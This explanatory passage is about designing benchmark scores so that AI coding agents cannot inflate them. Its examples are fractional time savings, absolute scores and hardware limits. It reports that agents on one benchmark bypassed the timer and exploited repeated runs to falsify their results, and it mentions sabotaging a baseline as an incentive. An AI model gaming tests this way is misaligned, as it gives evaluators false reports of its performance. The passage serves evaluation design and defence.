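Changing the formula for the score can also limit the damage. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) rewards agents for the fraction of the baseline's running time that they save, so a correct program that runs twice as fast as the baseline earns 0.5. This caps the reward at 1, whereas a speed-up ratio has no upper limit. But if an agent could double the baseline's running time, the same program would earn 0.75, so designers still need to protect the baseline.

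An absolute score removes the incentive to harm a rival. Evaluations of chat models could report accuracy on questions with known answers beside the win rate, since a model can win 90% of comparisons by being wrong less often than a poor opponent. Evaluations of programs could report the running time itself or compare it with a physical limit. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) scores graphics-chip programs against the limits of the hardware, which no agent can lower.

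Agents can still falsify their own results under a fixed standard. *SOL-ExecBench* found agents bypassing the timer and exploiting the test's repeated runs of the same computation. Its designers responded by isolating the test environment, and they have a person review any program before it becomes a new scoring baseline.
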